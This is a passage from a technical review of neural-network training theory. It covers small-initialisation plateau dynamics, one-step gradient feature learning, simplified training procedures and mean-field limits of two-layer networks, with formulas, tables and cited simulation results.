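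The theorem holds for any number of neurons, as long as λ is below a threshold that depends only on the data. Earlier theorems show that infinitely wide two-layer networks reach the lowest possible loss, but those theorems assume either a differentiable activation or infinitely many examples. The result also depends on starting with output weights at least as large as the input weights, because the conservation law for ReLU then stops the output weights from changing sign. With other initial weights, some output weights change sign, and the network can fit these three points.

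In a simulation on a larger dataset, the network ended up equivalent to one with five neurons, although an exact fit needed eight. Boursier and Flammarion suggest that such solutions may still predict well on new data because they are simple.

### Which directions dominate

G may have several maxima of different heights. A neuron that has settled in the direction of a unit vector v grows at the rate |G(v)|, so neurons at the highest maximum or the lowest minimum grow fastest. For classification with a slightly smoothed ReLU, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) prove in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* that only the directions with the largest |G| matter as the starting weights shrink to zero. When the fastest neurons reach a given small size, all the others are still negligible. If the growth rates are similar, the starting weights may have to be extremely small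 for this separation to be clear, as with the modes of a linear network.

Tsoy and Konstantinov also show that the network keeps behaving like a much smaller one, with one neuron for each leading direction, until the weights reach a small size that does not depend on the starting scale. They apply this to data in four clusters at right angles, where opposite clusters share a label, so no straight line separates the two classes. G then has four leading directions, one per cluster. The probability that a network with m neurons misses any of them is at most about 4 × (¾)^m, or 1.3% for 20 neurons.

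In a simulation with 4,096 ordinary ReLU neurons, almost all of them ended up in these four directions, and the few exceptions had smaller weights. The same happened when the clusters were 60 degrees apart, a case the theorem for this dataset does not cover. Tsoy and Konstantinov also prove that the network keeps only these four directions when training continues indefinitely, if a four-neuron network does. Their simulations support this condition.

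### Accuracy can change before the loss does

While the network's output is tiny, the loss hardly moves, but a classifier's accuracy can change a great deal because it depends only on which class has the highest score. In *The Accuracy Well*, Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026) found that when the starting weights are very small, accuracy often rises quickly, drops, and recovers much later. The low point usually comes around the time the loss begins to fall noticeably. They observed this pattern in both training and test accuracy, in ReLU networks trained on MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits), convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, and linear networks.

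The mode equations for a two-layer linear network show how this can happen. Near zero, both weight vectors of mode α approach ½c_α e^(s_α t), where c_α is the sum of their random starting values. For an input along mode β, the score for output α is therefore about

¼ (c_α·c_β) e^((s_α + s_β)t).

With H hidden neurons, c_β·c_β is typically about √H times as large as c_α·c_β, so the correct output has the highest score at first. But if mode α is stronger than mode β, the wrong output's score grows faster.

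Gusev and colleagues trained networks to map each of a set of symbols to a randomly chosen symbol. In this task, the strength s of a mode is the square root of the number of inputs that share an output. An output shared by four inputs has s = 2, and one that belongs to a single input has s = 1. With 100 hidden neurons, the more common output's score for that single input can overtake the correct output's score at t ≈ 2.3. If the weights started at 10⁻⁶, every score is still below one millionth at that time. Accuracy recovers only after the stronger modes stop growing and the weaker ones catch up.

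This explanation also accounts for why Gusev and colleagues found no drop in two-layer networks when every input has its own output. All the modes are then equally strong, so none overtakes another. A drop did appear with three layers. A linear model with a single weight matrix showed no drop on MNIST. Gusev and colleagues also prove versions of the rise and fall for linear networks, including an example in which accuracy approaches 100%, then 0%, then 100% again.

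For nonlinear networks, their account is heuristic. In a ReLU network trained on MNIST, they measured how many hidden neurons contributed to the scores and how many classes the network predicted. Both numbers fell sharply near the low point and then rose again, as the linear case would suggest.

### How a smooth activation breaks the conservation law

The results for two-layer ReLU networks rely on the fact that the difference between the squared sizes of the two layers' weights stays constant during training. Rawal and DeWeese extend the approach to deep networks with smooth activations by calculating how fast this difference changes in those networks.

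Let W_ℓ be the weight matrix of layer ℓ and z the list of numbers that enter its activation functions, so the next layer computes W_{ℓ+1}σ(z). Under gradient flow, the squared size |W|² of any weight matrix changes at −2 times the rate at which the loss changes when W is multiplied by 1 + s, starting from s = 0. For two neighbouring layers, this multiplication has different effects:

- Multiplying W_{ℓ+1} by 1 + s multiplies the output of σ, which adds s W_{ℓ+1}σ(z).
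- Multiplying W_ℓ by 1 + s multiplies the argument of σ, which adds s W_{ℓ+1}(zσ'(z)) for small s.

Subtracting one from the other gives

d/dt (|W_{ℓ+1}|² − |W_ℓ|²) = 2E[g·W_{ℓ+1}(zσ'(z) − σ(z))],

where g is the derivative of the loss on one example with respect to W_{ℓ+1}σ(z). This identity is exact and holds for any differentiable loss. For ReLU, the last bracket is zero and the difference is constant. For tanh, the bracket is about −⅔z³ when z is small:

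| z | tanh z | zσ'(z) − σ(z) | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0100 | −0.0000007 | 0.007% |
| 0.1 | 0.0997 | −0.0007 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 0.762 | −0.342 | 45% |

For GELU and SiLU, two smooth activations common in large models, the bracketed term shrinks as z² instead of z³. Either way, the drift is negligible near zero, so layers that start at similar small sizes must grow together. Rawal and DeWeese also derive a matrix version of the identity, because the proof has to control the directions of the weights as well as their total size.

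### The time needed to leave the first plateau

Suppose the weights in the first r layers start at a small scale ε and those in the remaining layers at order one. While all activations stay close to zero, the network is almost linear and can detect only the linear correlation between input and target, given by the vector E[yx]. Let X be the factor by which the first layer amplifies a signal in the direction of E[yx], and let S be the correlation between the network's output and the linear part of the target.

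Rawal and DeWeese show that X² grows at a rate proportional to S, and that S grows at a rate at least proportional to X^(2r−2). Dividing the second rate by the first and integrating shows that S is at least proportional to X^r once X has grown well beyond its starting size. Then X² grows at least as fast as a constant times X^r, which is equivalent to

dX/dt ≥ constant × X^(r−1).

A matching upper bound on the growth of the small layers leads to the growth equation with p = r. With Γ = |E[yx]|, the time to reach a fixed small threshold scales as follows:

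| Layers that start small | Escape time | Effect of making ε ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/Γ | Almost none |
| 2 | ln(1/ε)/Γ | Adds a fixed amount |
| 3 | 1/(εΓ) | Multiplies the time by 10 |
| 4 | 1/(ε²Γ) | Multiplies the time by 100 |

If two layers of a ten-layer network start small, the time it takes to escape the initial plateau grows only logarithmically as the starting weights in those layers shrink. Total depth, width and the choice of activation affect only the constant multiplying the logarithm. During the escape, the small layers, which limit the signal, change by about as much as their final size, while the other layers barely move. Every activation stays in its nearly linear range throughout.

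Γ is the length of a vector, so the contributions from different parts of a target can cancel. If a target is the sum of two equally strong functions, each depending on a different direction, Γ gets smaller and the plateau gets longer as their contributions turn towards opposite directions, even though neither function gets weaker. An analyst can calculate Γ from a dataset before training.

### Tests on synthetic data and images

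Rawal and DeWeese trained networks with one to six small layers on synthetic data. They accurately predicted the escape times at other starting scales after fitting only one constant for each value of r. They repeated the test on networks with four small layers using tanh, GELU and SiLU activations, and found nearly the same dependence on ε.

To test the role of Γ, they fitted a constant on a simple target whose inputs had equal variance, then used it to make predictions for targets with unequal input variances and partly cancelling contributions. These predictions were also accurate. In a separate comparison of 18 conditions, predictions based on Γ had an average error of 0.8%, while formulas that combined the strengths of the target's parts but ignored the angles between them were wrong by 38% to 49%.

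Rawal and DeWeese ran tests on image inputs from MNIST and CIFAR-10, first with artificial targets and then with targets based on the class labels. For each kind of target, they fitted one constant on a single MNIST condition and used it to predict the times for all the others, including those on CIFAR-10. In a third test, with two to five small layers, they fitted one constant for each r on MNIST. The predictions were close to the measured times in all three tests, and also held for ordinary gradient descent and for stochastic gradient descent with small batches.

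These are strong tests of how the escape time depends on ε and Γ, but every prediction includes a fitted constant, so they do not test whether the length of the plateau can be predicted from first principles. They also covered only fully connected networks with a single output.

The theory requires Γ to be positive. For a single-index target with Gaussian inputs, this means an information exponent of 1. If the target is z² or z³ − 3z, E[yx] is zero and the law does not apply. Any escape then depends on nonlinear terms that the analysis treats as small errors. The theory also excludes ReLU, which is not smooth at zero.

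The law also covers only the first escape. By then, the network has learned little more than a linear function in the direction E[yx]. If the target depends on several directions, the overlaps with all of them grow in fixed proportions, so they do not produce separate steps in the loss. After the escape, the small layers have grown mainly in one direction and may still be tiny in others, so the same argument does not directly apply to the new weights.

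### The order of later features

*Alternating Gradient Flows*, by Kunin and colleagues, approximates the whole sequence of plateaus and drops, but only for two-layer networks. It divides the neurons into active ones and dormant ones, whose weights are still close to zero. While the loss is on a plateau, the active neurons stay at a minimum of the loss that they can reach on their own. The residual is then constant, and each dormant neuron evolves independently. It climbs its utility,

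U(a, w) = E[a σ(w·x)(y − f_A(x))],

where f_A is the combined output of the active neurons. Before any neuron is active, f_A is zero and U is a·G(w), so the first step is the alignment described above. On later plateaus, the residual takes the place of the target.

Let θ contain all the weights of a dormant neuron, and let κ be the degree of the first non-zero term of the utility near zero. The neuron's size then follows

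d|θ|/dt = κ U(θ/|θ|) |θ|^(κ−1),

which is the growth equation with p = κ and a rate that improves as the neuron turns. Integrating it gives the time at which the neuron would reach size 1. For κ = 2, as with ReLU, this happens when 2U, added up over time, reaches ln(1/|θ(0)|).

The first neuron to reach size 1 becomes active. All the active neurons then follow gradient flow on the loss together until they reach a new minimum. The method treats this drop in the loss as instantaneous because it is very short compared with the plateau. The remaining neurons keep their current sizes and directions, but the new residual defines new utilities for them.

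A diagonal linear network, f(x) = Σ u_i v_i x_i, is a simple example. Its "neurons" are the pairs (u_i, v_i), and the greatest utility of each is half the absolute correlation between x_i and the residual. Suppose all inputs have variance 1 and the target is 2x₁ + x₂. A third input, x₃, has no effect on the target but has correlation 0.6 with x₁ and 0 with x₂. At the start, the correlations of the three inputs with the target are 2, 1 and 1.2, so the weights for x₃ initially grow faster than those for x₂. If time is measured in units of the logarithm of one over the starting size, x₁ becomes active at time 0.5. The residual is then x₂, which has no correlation with x₃, so x₃ never becomes active, while x₂ does at time 1.

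For these networks, Kunin and colleagues prove that the method gives the correct sequence of solutions and activation times as the starting weights shrink to zero. They do this by showing that the method matches an algorithm others had already derived from gradient flow. For fully connected linear networks, they conjecture the corresponding result, and their simulations support it. There is still no proof for general two-layer networks.

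### Fourier features in modular addition

Kunin and colleagues also apply the method to a nonlinear task, addition modulo p, in which numbers wrap around after p − 1. They represent the number a by a fixed pattern of p values, shifted cyclically by a places. The network, which has quadratic activations, receives the patterns for a and b and has to produce the pattern for a + b.

Any such pattern is a sum of cosine waves of different frequencies. The calculation shows that a dormant neuron's utility is greatest when all its weights are cosine waves of the pattern's strongest frequency, with phases that satisfy one simple relation. The utility has no other local maxima, so almost every neuron turns towards this frequency. Six or more such neurons can together reproduce that frequency's whole contribution to the target. The utility of the remaining neurons then has the same form as before, but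 without the learned frequency. The network should therefore learn the frequencies in order of strength, strongest first.

In a simulation with p = 20 and 18 neurons, the pattern contained three frequencies with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned them in that order. Learning each one reduces the loss in proportion to the square of its strength, so the three drops account for 76%, 19% and 5% of the total. The theory's lower bound on each waiting time is inversely proportional to the cube of the strength, so halving the strength multiplies the bound by eight if the dormant neurons have the same size.

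For simplicity, the derivation assumes that a whole group of neurons becomes active together, although the method activates one at a time, and it estimates the waiting times as if alignment were immediate. Most earlier studies of this task used a different representation, with a 1 in position a and zeros elsewhere. All frequencies are equally strong in that pattern, so the rule does not predict their order, and the random starting weights must determine it.

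### Later plateaus in deeper networks

*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (Kumar and Haupt, 2025) studies deeper networks whose output is multiplied by c^L when all the weights are multiplied by c. ReLU networks without biases have this property, with L equal to the number of layers. Kumar and Haupt had earlier shown that the weights of such a network, treated as one long vector, settle in a direction while they are still close to zero. This direction is a stationary point of the correlation between the network's output and the target. In a typical simulation with an activation such as max(0, z)², only one neuron in each layer had non-zero weights at that point in training.

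The new theorem covers later plateaus in the loss, near saddles where some hidden neurons have zero incoming and outgoing weights. Close to such a saddle, the network's output is the sum of a term that does not depend on these neurons, a term that is homogeneous in their weights, and smaller terms. These neurons' weights therefore stay small while their direction converges, as happens near the origin. The direction now depends on the residual, which is the target minus the network's output at the saddle, rather than on the target itself.

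Later waits can be much shorter than the first. In a network with two hidden layers and the activation z², the output near the origin has degree 7 in the weights, so the first wait grows as 1/δ⁵ for weights of size δ. Near a later saddle, the signal already passes through active neurons in the other layers, so the leading term has degree only 3 in the dormant weights. If these have size δ, the wait grows as 1/δ.

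Researchers know only from simulations what happens after the network leaves such a saddle. In these simulations, gradient descent approached another saddle of the same kind, with more active neurons. Kumar and Haupt based a training algorithm, Neuron Pursuit, on this observation. It starts with one neuron per layer, then alternates between minimising the loss and adding neurons with specially chosen weights. The algorithm was able to learn in their experiments, but this does not prove that ordinary gradient descent follows the same path.

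### How small the weights have to be

Ordinary initialisation typically gives each weight a size of about 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs to its neuron, so that signals keep roughly the same size from layer to layer. A neuron's vector of input weights then has a length of order one. In Boursier and Flammarion's set-up, with m neurons, this length is typically at most λ/√m. For 1,000 neurons, that is about 0.03 or less even at λ = 1, and the theorems require λ to be below a threshold. The paper gives a formula for the threshold, but for general data it is unclear how it changes with the number of examples or input dimensions.

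Rawal and DeWeese make small layers by multiplying standard random weights by ε. The starting scale need not be far below the escape threshold. With four small layers, the fitted constant changed by less than 10% as the starting scale rose from 12% to 60% of the threshold. The threshold must be low enough to keep the activations nearly linear. At the standard scale, no layer restricts the signal in this way, and the escape law does not apply.

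Shrinking every layer of a deep network also makes training much slower. In a ten-layer network whose initial weights are already small enough for the law to hold, halving all the weights multiplies the escape time by 2⁸, or 256.

At larger starting scales, the stages merge. Gusev and colleagues found that accuracy then tends to rise more steadily, and Kunin and colleagues note that loss curves in practice often have no visible steps. They suggest that a smooth curve could consist of many small transitions, but this remains speculative.

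Effects resembling those in the small-weight theory can also appear with ordinary starting weights. Tsoy and Konstantinov trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on images that combined a handwritten digit with a CIFAR-10 picture of the matching class. They multiplied the usual starting weights by 1/32. When they later paired the pictures with random digits, a classifier trained on the network's features identified at most about 45% of the pictures, compared with about 90% for a network trained on pictures alone. The network had relied mainly on the simpler digits. It also did so with unscaled starting weights, so this bias does not require small weights. The experiment does not show that early alignment causes the bias.

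Boursier and Flammarion suggest that an intermediate scale for the initial weights may work best in practice, since very small weights can lead to a poor fit to the training data and large ones can lead to lazy training. They consider the intermediate range even harder to analyse than either extreme.

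## Studying one large step or a modified training procedure

Ordinary networks do not start with the very small weights that make the early equations tractable, so many theorists keep the starting weights at their usual size and change the training procedure to one they can analyse. The most drastic change is to train the hidden layer for a single gradient step. The gradient is computed while the weights are still random and independent of the data, so theorists do not need to track how the neurons change together. However, the analysis covers only the very beginning of training, and the step has to be unusually large to produce nonlinear features.

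### Why the first gradient is nearly a rank-one matrix

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, worked out this step for a two-layer network with N hidden neurons, d standard Gaussian inputs and n training examples, all growing in proportion. Each vector w_i starts with a length of about 1, and each output weight a_i has a size of about 1/√N. A further factor of 1/√N in front of the network makes its initial output negligible, so the residual is almost equal to y. A step with learning rate η then changes w_i by

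Δw_i ≈ η a_i E[y σ'(w_i·x) x],

where E averages over the n examples.

Now split the activation into a linear part and a remainder, σ(z) = μz + τ(z). Here μ = E[zσ(z)] for a standard Gaussian z, and τ is uncorrelated with z. The slope is μ + τ'(z), so

Δw_i ≈ ημ a_i β + η a_i E[y τ'(w_i·x) x], with β = E[yx].

The first term moves every neuron along the same vector β, by an amount proportional to that neuron's output weight. The rows of this term are all multiples of β, so it has rank one.

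The second term points in a different direction for each neuron, because τ'(w_i·x) depends on w_i and averages to zero over Gaussian inputs. For a single neuron, this term can match the first term in length, since sampling noise is large when n is close to d, but the terms for different neurons do not add up along a common direction. Ba and colleagues prove that the gradient differs from a rank-one matrix by at most a fraction of order (ln n)²/√n, measured by the largest singular value.

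The shared vector β is useful if the target has a linear part. For a single-index target y = g(w*·x), let μ* = E[zg(z)]. With unlimited data, β equals μ*w*. With n examples, its overlap with w* is about

μ*/√(μ*² + E[y²]d/n).

For g = tanh and noiseless labels, the cosine between β and the target direction is 0.69 when n = d and 0.95 when n = 10d. One step therefore finds a direction much closer to the target than any in the starting weights. If μ* is zero, as it is for z² or z³ − 3z, β contains only noise.

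### Small and large steps

The step moves each neuron along β by about η/√N. With N = 10,000 and η of order 1, this is about 1% of the neuron's length. But all 10,000 neurons move along the same line, so together they can produce a singular value separate from those of the random weights. For N = d, n = 4d, a tanh activation and a single ReLU target without label noise, Ba and colleagues' formula gives an isolated singular value once η exceeds about 2.7. In this setting, the overlap between its input direction and w* is 0.69 at η = 5. Larger steps raise the overlap to at most 0.82, because β is noisy.

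To test whether the new features help, Ba and colleagues fit the output layer on new examples by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. They compare the result with ridge regression on features or kernels chosen without looking at the data, including the tangent kernel at initialization and a broad class of rotation-invariant kernels. When n is proportional to d, ridge regression on these fixed features or kernels can't learn more than the linear part of the target, so its test error is at least the variance of the nonlinear part.

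A step with η of order 1 does not remove this limit. For odd activations, Ba and colleagues prove that such a step always lowers the error if both μ and μ* are non-zero, but that the new features still act like noisy linear functions of the input. This remains true after any fixed number of such steps. The individual neurons have moved too little to become useful nonlinear features.

With a step size η of order √N, one step moves each neuron's weight vector by an amount comparable to its length. If n is much larger than d, neuron i then computes approximately σ(w_i·x + κ_i z), where w_i is its starting weight vector, z = w*·x, and κ_i is proportional to a_i. The random term w_i·x acts like noise that differs between neurons, so averaging over many neurons with the same κ gives E[σ(κz + ξ)], where ξ is a standard Gaussian.

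For σ = erf, this average is erf(κz/√3), so neurons with κ close to √3 can reproduce the target erf(z). Because the output weights are random, some neurons have nearly this value for any η of order √N. Ba and colleagues prove that the error then falls in proportion to d/n once n/d is large enough. As long as n stays proportional to d, more data cannot bring the fixed kernels' error below 0.040, a modest 8.6% of the target's variance. They also prove an advantage when σ and the target function are both tanh, but stress that the advantage depends on the pair of functions and that most targets probably need more than one step.

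### Steps of intermediate size

Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, studied learning rates that grow as n^α, with α between 0 and ½. They expanded σ(w_i·x + ημa_i β·x) in powers of the shift ημa_i β·x. The degree-k term adds a function proportional to (β·x)^k to the features, scaled by (ηa_i)^k for neuron i.

The rest is a comparison of sizes. Over n examples and N neurons, with n proportional to N, the degree-k term has a largest singular value of order n^(kα + ½ − (k−1)/2). For the random features it is of order √n. The degree-k term stands out when kα exceeds (k − 1)/2, or equivalently when α exceeds (k − 1)/(2k). The thresholds for degrees 1 to 4 are 0, ¼, ⅓ and ⅜. Ignoring constants, this gives the following for n = N = 10,000:

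| Learning rate | Change in a neuron of length 1 | Powers of β·x that stand out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0.01 to 0.1 | First |
| 10 to 22 | 0.1 to 0.22 | First and second |
| 22 to 32 | 0.22 to 0.32 | First to third |
| About 100 | About 1 | No fixed limit on the degree |

In the limit of large n, the test error is constant within each range of learning rates and can drop only at the thresholds. Moniri and colleagues calculate the first two drops. The second is proportional to the square of the target's quadratic coefficient and to the fourth power of its linear coefficient. The network can therefore learn a quadratic function along β from one large step, but it finds β only through the linear part of the target. If the linear part is zero, the step does not change the limiting error.

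In a simulation with 1,000 examples, 500 neurons and 300 inputs, two targets with equally strong linear parts gave similar errors for learning rates below n^(1/4). Above that value, the error fell further for the target with a quadratic part. The simulation could not show sharp steps because, at this size, the range of learning rates for second-degree features is only about 5.6 to 10.

### The exact error after a large step

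At the largest scaling, a finite list of powers no longer describes the features. Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*, replace the trained weights with random weights plus one rank-one term. They start with equal output weights, so each neuron moves by the same multiple s of the average gradient, with s of order 1. The strength r of the rank-one term and the variance c of the random part of a neuron's input are then

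r = sμ√(μ*² + E[y²]d/n), c = 1 + s²(d/n) E[y²] E[(σ'(z) − μ)²].

The second term of c comes from the part of the gradient that differs between neurons. It behaves like extra noise.

Let z now be the projection of the input onto the learned direction, and let ξ be Gaussian with variance c. Two functions describe the average behaviour of the neurons:

A(z) = E[σ(rz + ξ)], B(z) = E[ξσ(rz + ξ)]/c.

If γ is the overlap between the learned direction and w*, the test error after refitting the output layer is

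E[(g(γz + √(1−γ²) z′) − mA(z) − ζzB(z) − ψz′B(z)/√(1−γ²))² + q(z) − ψ²B(z)²/(1−γ²)].

The variable z′ is an independent standard Gaussian that represents the part of w* that the step did not capture, and q(z) is the variance from the remaining random features. A finite set of equations determines m, ζ, ψ and the two constants in q, and a computer can solve them without simulating a network.

The formula is exact for the simplified model in the limit of large dimensions, but Cui and colleagues derived it with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from physics. Its predictions closely matched their simulations of the original network in 2,000 dimensions.

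It also shows that symmetry among the starting output weights limits what a single step can learn. If these weights are all equal, every neuron shifts by the same amount, so even if the step finds w* exactly, the refitted network can approximate the target only by a combination of A(z) and zB(z). If they start with V different values, up to 2V functions are available.

### What happens after the first step

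One-step theory also applies to deep networks if they are linear. Bhandarkar and Hanin find that a single step gives every layer of a deep linear network a low-rank component aligned with the target. Further steps are harder to analyse because, after the first step, the weights depend on the data and on one another.

In *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, Moniri and Hassani (2026) add a second training step to a nonlinear two-layer network while keeping the output weights fixed. If the two learning rates grow as N^α₁ and N^α₂, with both exponents below ½, the number of isolated singular values is α₂/(½ − α₁), rounded down. For example, α₁ = 0.3 and α₂ = 0.45 give two. Whether the corresponding directions are useful depends partly on which data the second step uses. If it uses new examples, the target must still have a linear part. Reusing the first batch can remove this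 requirement, as in the narrower networks discussed earlier.

Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, combine an analysis of the first step with simulations of later ones. Their basic model has one layer of weights W and several outputs, and learns from a teacher whose weight matrix W* has rank one. In the linear case with unlimited Gaussian data, t steps of size ε give

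W(t) = (1 − ε)^t W(0) + (1 − (1 − ε)^t) W*.

The random part of the weights shrinks while the teacher's part grows. With twice as many inputs as outputs and random weights of standard size, an isolated singular value appears after one step if the step size ε is above 0.46. At ε = 0.1, it appears at the sixth step. Several small steps can therefore have the same effect as one large step.

With a nonlinear activation, the first step still has the form W(1) = (1 − bε)W(0) + aεW*, where a and b are averages over Gaussian variables. For ReLU, a = ¼ and b = ½, which raises the one-step threshold in this example to about 1.25. In Park and colleagues' simulations of later steps, the boundaries calculated for the first step with tanh still roughly separated successful from unsuccessful alignment after 75 steps, although alignment had spread to smaller learning rates. This suggests that the first step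 is a useful guide to later training in this model, but the evidence about later steps comes from simulations.

### Other ways to simplify training

Analyses that follow more than one step usually modify the procedure in other ways. The effect of each change is visible in the equation of motion,

dw_i/dt = a_i E[(y − f(x)) σ'(w_i·x) x].

Training the layers one after the other keeps a_i constant while w_i changes, which removes the separate equation for da_i/dt. Once the hidden layer is fixed, fitting the output layer is an ordinary regression problem. However, this procedure also removes the feedback between layers. *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (Demir and Doğan, 2026) studies one-pass training of both layers together and shows, in an idealised single-index setting, that the neurons' overlaps with the target direction quickly align with the output weights. A frozen output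 layer cannot take part in this process. Theorems about joint training, such as the one by Tinaz and colleagues for two ReLU neurons, cover much narrower cases.

A sign-paired start removes f(x) from the equation at the first step. Take any network g with random weights, make a copy g̃ with the same starting weights, and train

f(x) = (g(x) − g̃(x))/√2.

The two outputs cancel at the start. The gradient of f consists of the gradient of g divided by √2 and the same vector with a minus sign for the copy. The tangent kernel of f, ∇f(x)·∇f(x'), is therefore

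½∇g(x)·∇g(x') + ½∇g(x)·∇g(x') = ∇g(x)·∇g(x').

The minus signs cancel, so f has exactly the kernel that g had at the start. Hu and colleagues note that subtracting the network's initial output from all later outputs has the same effect.

The cancellation between paired neurons ends as soon as the weights move. Pairing also halves the number of independent starting directions. The two neurons in a pair first move in opposite directions, so if the output weights stay fixed and the activation is smooth, the even powers of these movements cancel in the output. Those terms contribute only after the output weights change.

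The correlation loss, 1 − E[y f(x)], removes f(x) at every step:

dw_i/dt = a_i E[y σ'(w_i·x) x].

Under the correlation loss with fixed output weights, each neuron evolves independently throughout training. But no neuron is affected by which features the others have already learned, and the gradient does not shrink as the network fits the target. If the output weights can grow, the loss can fall without limit. Moniri and Hassani point out that the squared loss is effectively equivalent to the correlation loss for the initial weights usually used in one-step analyses. Using the correlation loss is therefore harmless at first, but it becomes a more serious simplification as the network's output grows.

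Some analyses keep each w_i on a sphere by rescaling it to length 1 after every step. For small steps this removes the part of the update that points along w_i. Writing D_i for the average in the equation of motion, the equation becomes

dw_i/dt = a_i(D_i − (D_i·w_i)w_i).

If each w_i is constrained to unit norm, w_i·x always has variance 1 for standard Gaussian inputs, so the Hermite coefficients of the neuron's response stay constant and its overlap with w* can be enough to describe the neuron. The constraint eliminates weight growth, including the slow growth from a small initialization, and the balance between layers. It can also change the result, as Braun and colleagues show for inputs with unequal variances. Moniri and Hassani analyse ordinary gradient steps without the constraint.

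Using new examples at every step changes the average E. On a fixed dataset, w_i depends on the training inputs after the first step, so w_i·x is no longer Gaussian on those inputs even if x is. A new example is independent of w_i, so the gradient equals its average over all possible data plus noise with mean zero. Ba and colleagues use separate data for their two stages for a similar reason. Using new examples rules out memorisation of individual examples, and it can make some targets much harder to learn than with repeated data.

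### Do the results apply to ordinary training?

One objection to these theorems is that they describe a different algorithm from ordinary training. The modifications can also interact, and they can affect how well the network performs. Demir and Doğan separate the hidden weights into a part along the target directions and a part perpendicular to them. The perpendicular inputs carry no information about the target, but joint training still builds structure in the perpendicular weights. In simulations with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 ReLU neurons, the largest eigenvalue of the perpendicular part rose from about 4 to about 63. Freezing the directions of the perpendicular weights reduced the error on new data. A change that simplifies the analysis may therefore make a network look better than it would be under ordinary training.

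Shi, Wei and Liang (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, study a training procedure that is very artificial but may still be informative. Each input is a combination of patterns, and the label depends on how many of k relevant patterns are present. The procedure uses a sign-paired initialisation, exact averages over the data and noise inside the neurons. In the first step, it also applies weight decay just strong enough to erase the starting weights, so that only the gradient remains.

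Modifying the training procedure makes it possible to follow how features form. The first gradient has a clear component along every relevant pattern and only small components along the others, but when there are many irrelevant patterns, the small components can together outweigh the useful ones. The second step raises the ratio of useful to irrelevant components, and later steps train a classifier on the resulting features. In a simulation with 100 patterns, five of them relevant, a classifier trained on the features reached about 52% accuracy after the first step and about 100% after the second.

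Shi and colleagues also prove a limit for linear models on features chosen before seeing the data. If there are M bounded features and the model's weight vector has length at most B, some problem in their family gives a hinge loss (a standard classification loss) of at least

p(1 − √(2M)B/2^k),

where p is the probability that an irrelevant pattern appears. To avoid this loss, M or B must grow exponentially with k, while a gradient-trained network of polynomial size can reach any chosen positive error under the theorem's conditions. The limit holds however the linear model is trained. One provably successful network, even with an unusual training procedure, is therefore enough to establish an advantage over fixed features.

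This is a strong reply to the claim that modified procedures prove nothing about feature learning, but it gives less support to their predictions about speed, which depend on the step sizes and on the terms the analyst removed. Some evidence suggests that the mechanism is more general. When Shi and colleagues trained a network of 50 neurons to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, its weight vectors also gathered into two clusters over the first few steps.

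| Change | Term removed or simplified | Feature of real training lost |
|---|---|---|
| One large step | All gradients after the first | Gradual change and later features |
| Layers trained in turn | da_i/dt while w_i changes | Feedback between layers |
| Sign-paired start | f(x) at the first step | Independence of all starting neurons |
| Correlation loss | f(x) at every step | Competition between neurons, and a gradient that shrinks as the fit improves |
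| Weights on a sphere | Part of dw_i/dt along w_i | Growth of weights and balance between layers |
| New examples at every step | Dependence of w_i on the examples in E | Memorisation and the effects of repeated data |
| Weight decay that erases the start | w_i(0) after the first step | Influence of the random starting weights on later features |

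## Replacing individual neurons by averages in very large networks

An analyst can keep ordinary gradient descent and let the number of hidden neurons grow without limit. Neurons are hard to follow one at a time because they are interchangeable, which creates saddles and makes it impossible to say in advance which neuron will learn which feature. But the output depends only on how many neurons have each combination of weights, and in a very large network this distribution changes almost deterministically.

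### From a sum over neurons to a density

Suppose the network's output is an average over its m hidden neurons,

f(x) = (1/m) Σ a_i σ(w_i·x),

and the learning rate is m times larger to compensate. The equation of motion for w_i is then unchanged, but a single neuron now changes f by only about 1/m. Each neuron moves in a field that the whole population creates and that the neuron itself hardly affects. Physicists call this a mean-field description.

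Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, derive the limit from the loss. Let θ = (a, w) stand for all the weights of one neuron. Expanding the square gives

2L = E[y²] + (2/m) Σ V(θ_i) + (1/m²) Σ U(θ_i, θ_j),

where V(θ) = −E[y aσ(w·x)] and U(θ, θ') = E[aσ(w·x) a'σ(w'·x)]. The V term rewards neurons that correlate with the target, and the U term pushes apart neurons with similar outputs. For large m, a density ρ(θ) can replace the list of neurons, and each neuron moves down the slope of

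Ψ(θ) = V(θ) + ∫ U(θ, θ') ρ(θ') dθ'.

Neurons neither appear nor vanish during training, so the density at a point changes only when neurons flow in or out:

∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ∇Ψ).

This equation contains no neuron labels and no m. The coupling between neurons remains, because Ψ depends on ρ.

The output is linear in ρ and the squared loss is convex in the output, so the loss is convex in the density, although it is not convex in the weights. Training can still be hard, because gradient descent cannot remove neurons from one place and insert them in another, as mixing two densities would require. It has to move each neuron through the region in between, where the slope of Ψ may push it back.

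### What the convergence theorems leave out

Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, prove that if this flow converges, it converges to a global minimum. Their proof uses the rate at which the loss would change if a few more neurons appeared at θ. At a global minimum, this rate is zero wherever there are neurons and is never negative. At any other stopping point, it is negative for some θ, and if a few neurons already point in the direction of that θ, they grow and the flow escapes. The starting distribution therefore has to be spread widely enough, for instance by covering every direction, and they show that training preserves the property the proof needs. The proof also requires that multiplying some or all of a neuron's weights by a positive factor multiplies its output by a fixed power of that factor, as it does for ReLU.

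The theorem gives no rate, and Chizat and Bach describe their approach as nonquantitative. The escape argument also relies on an infinite population containing neurons close to every direction. In high dimensions, even a very wide network is unlikely to contain a neuron that overlaps much with a given direction.

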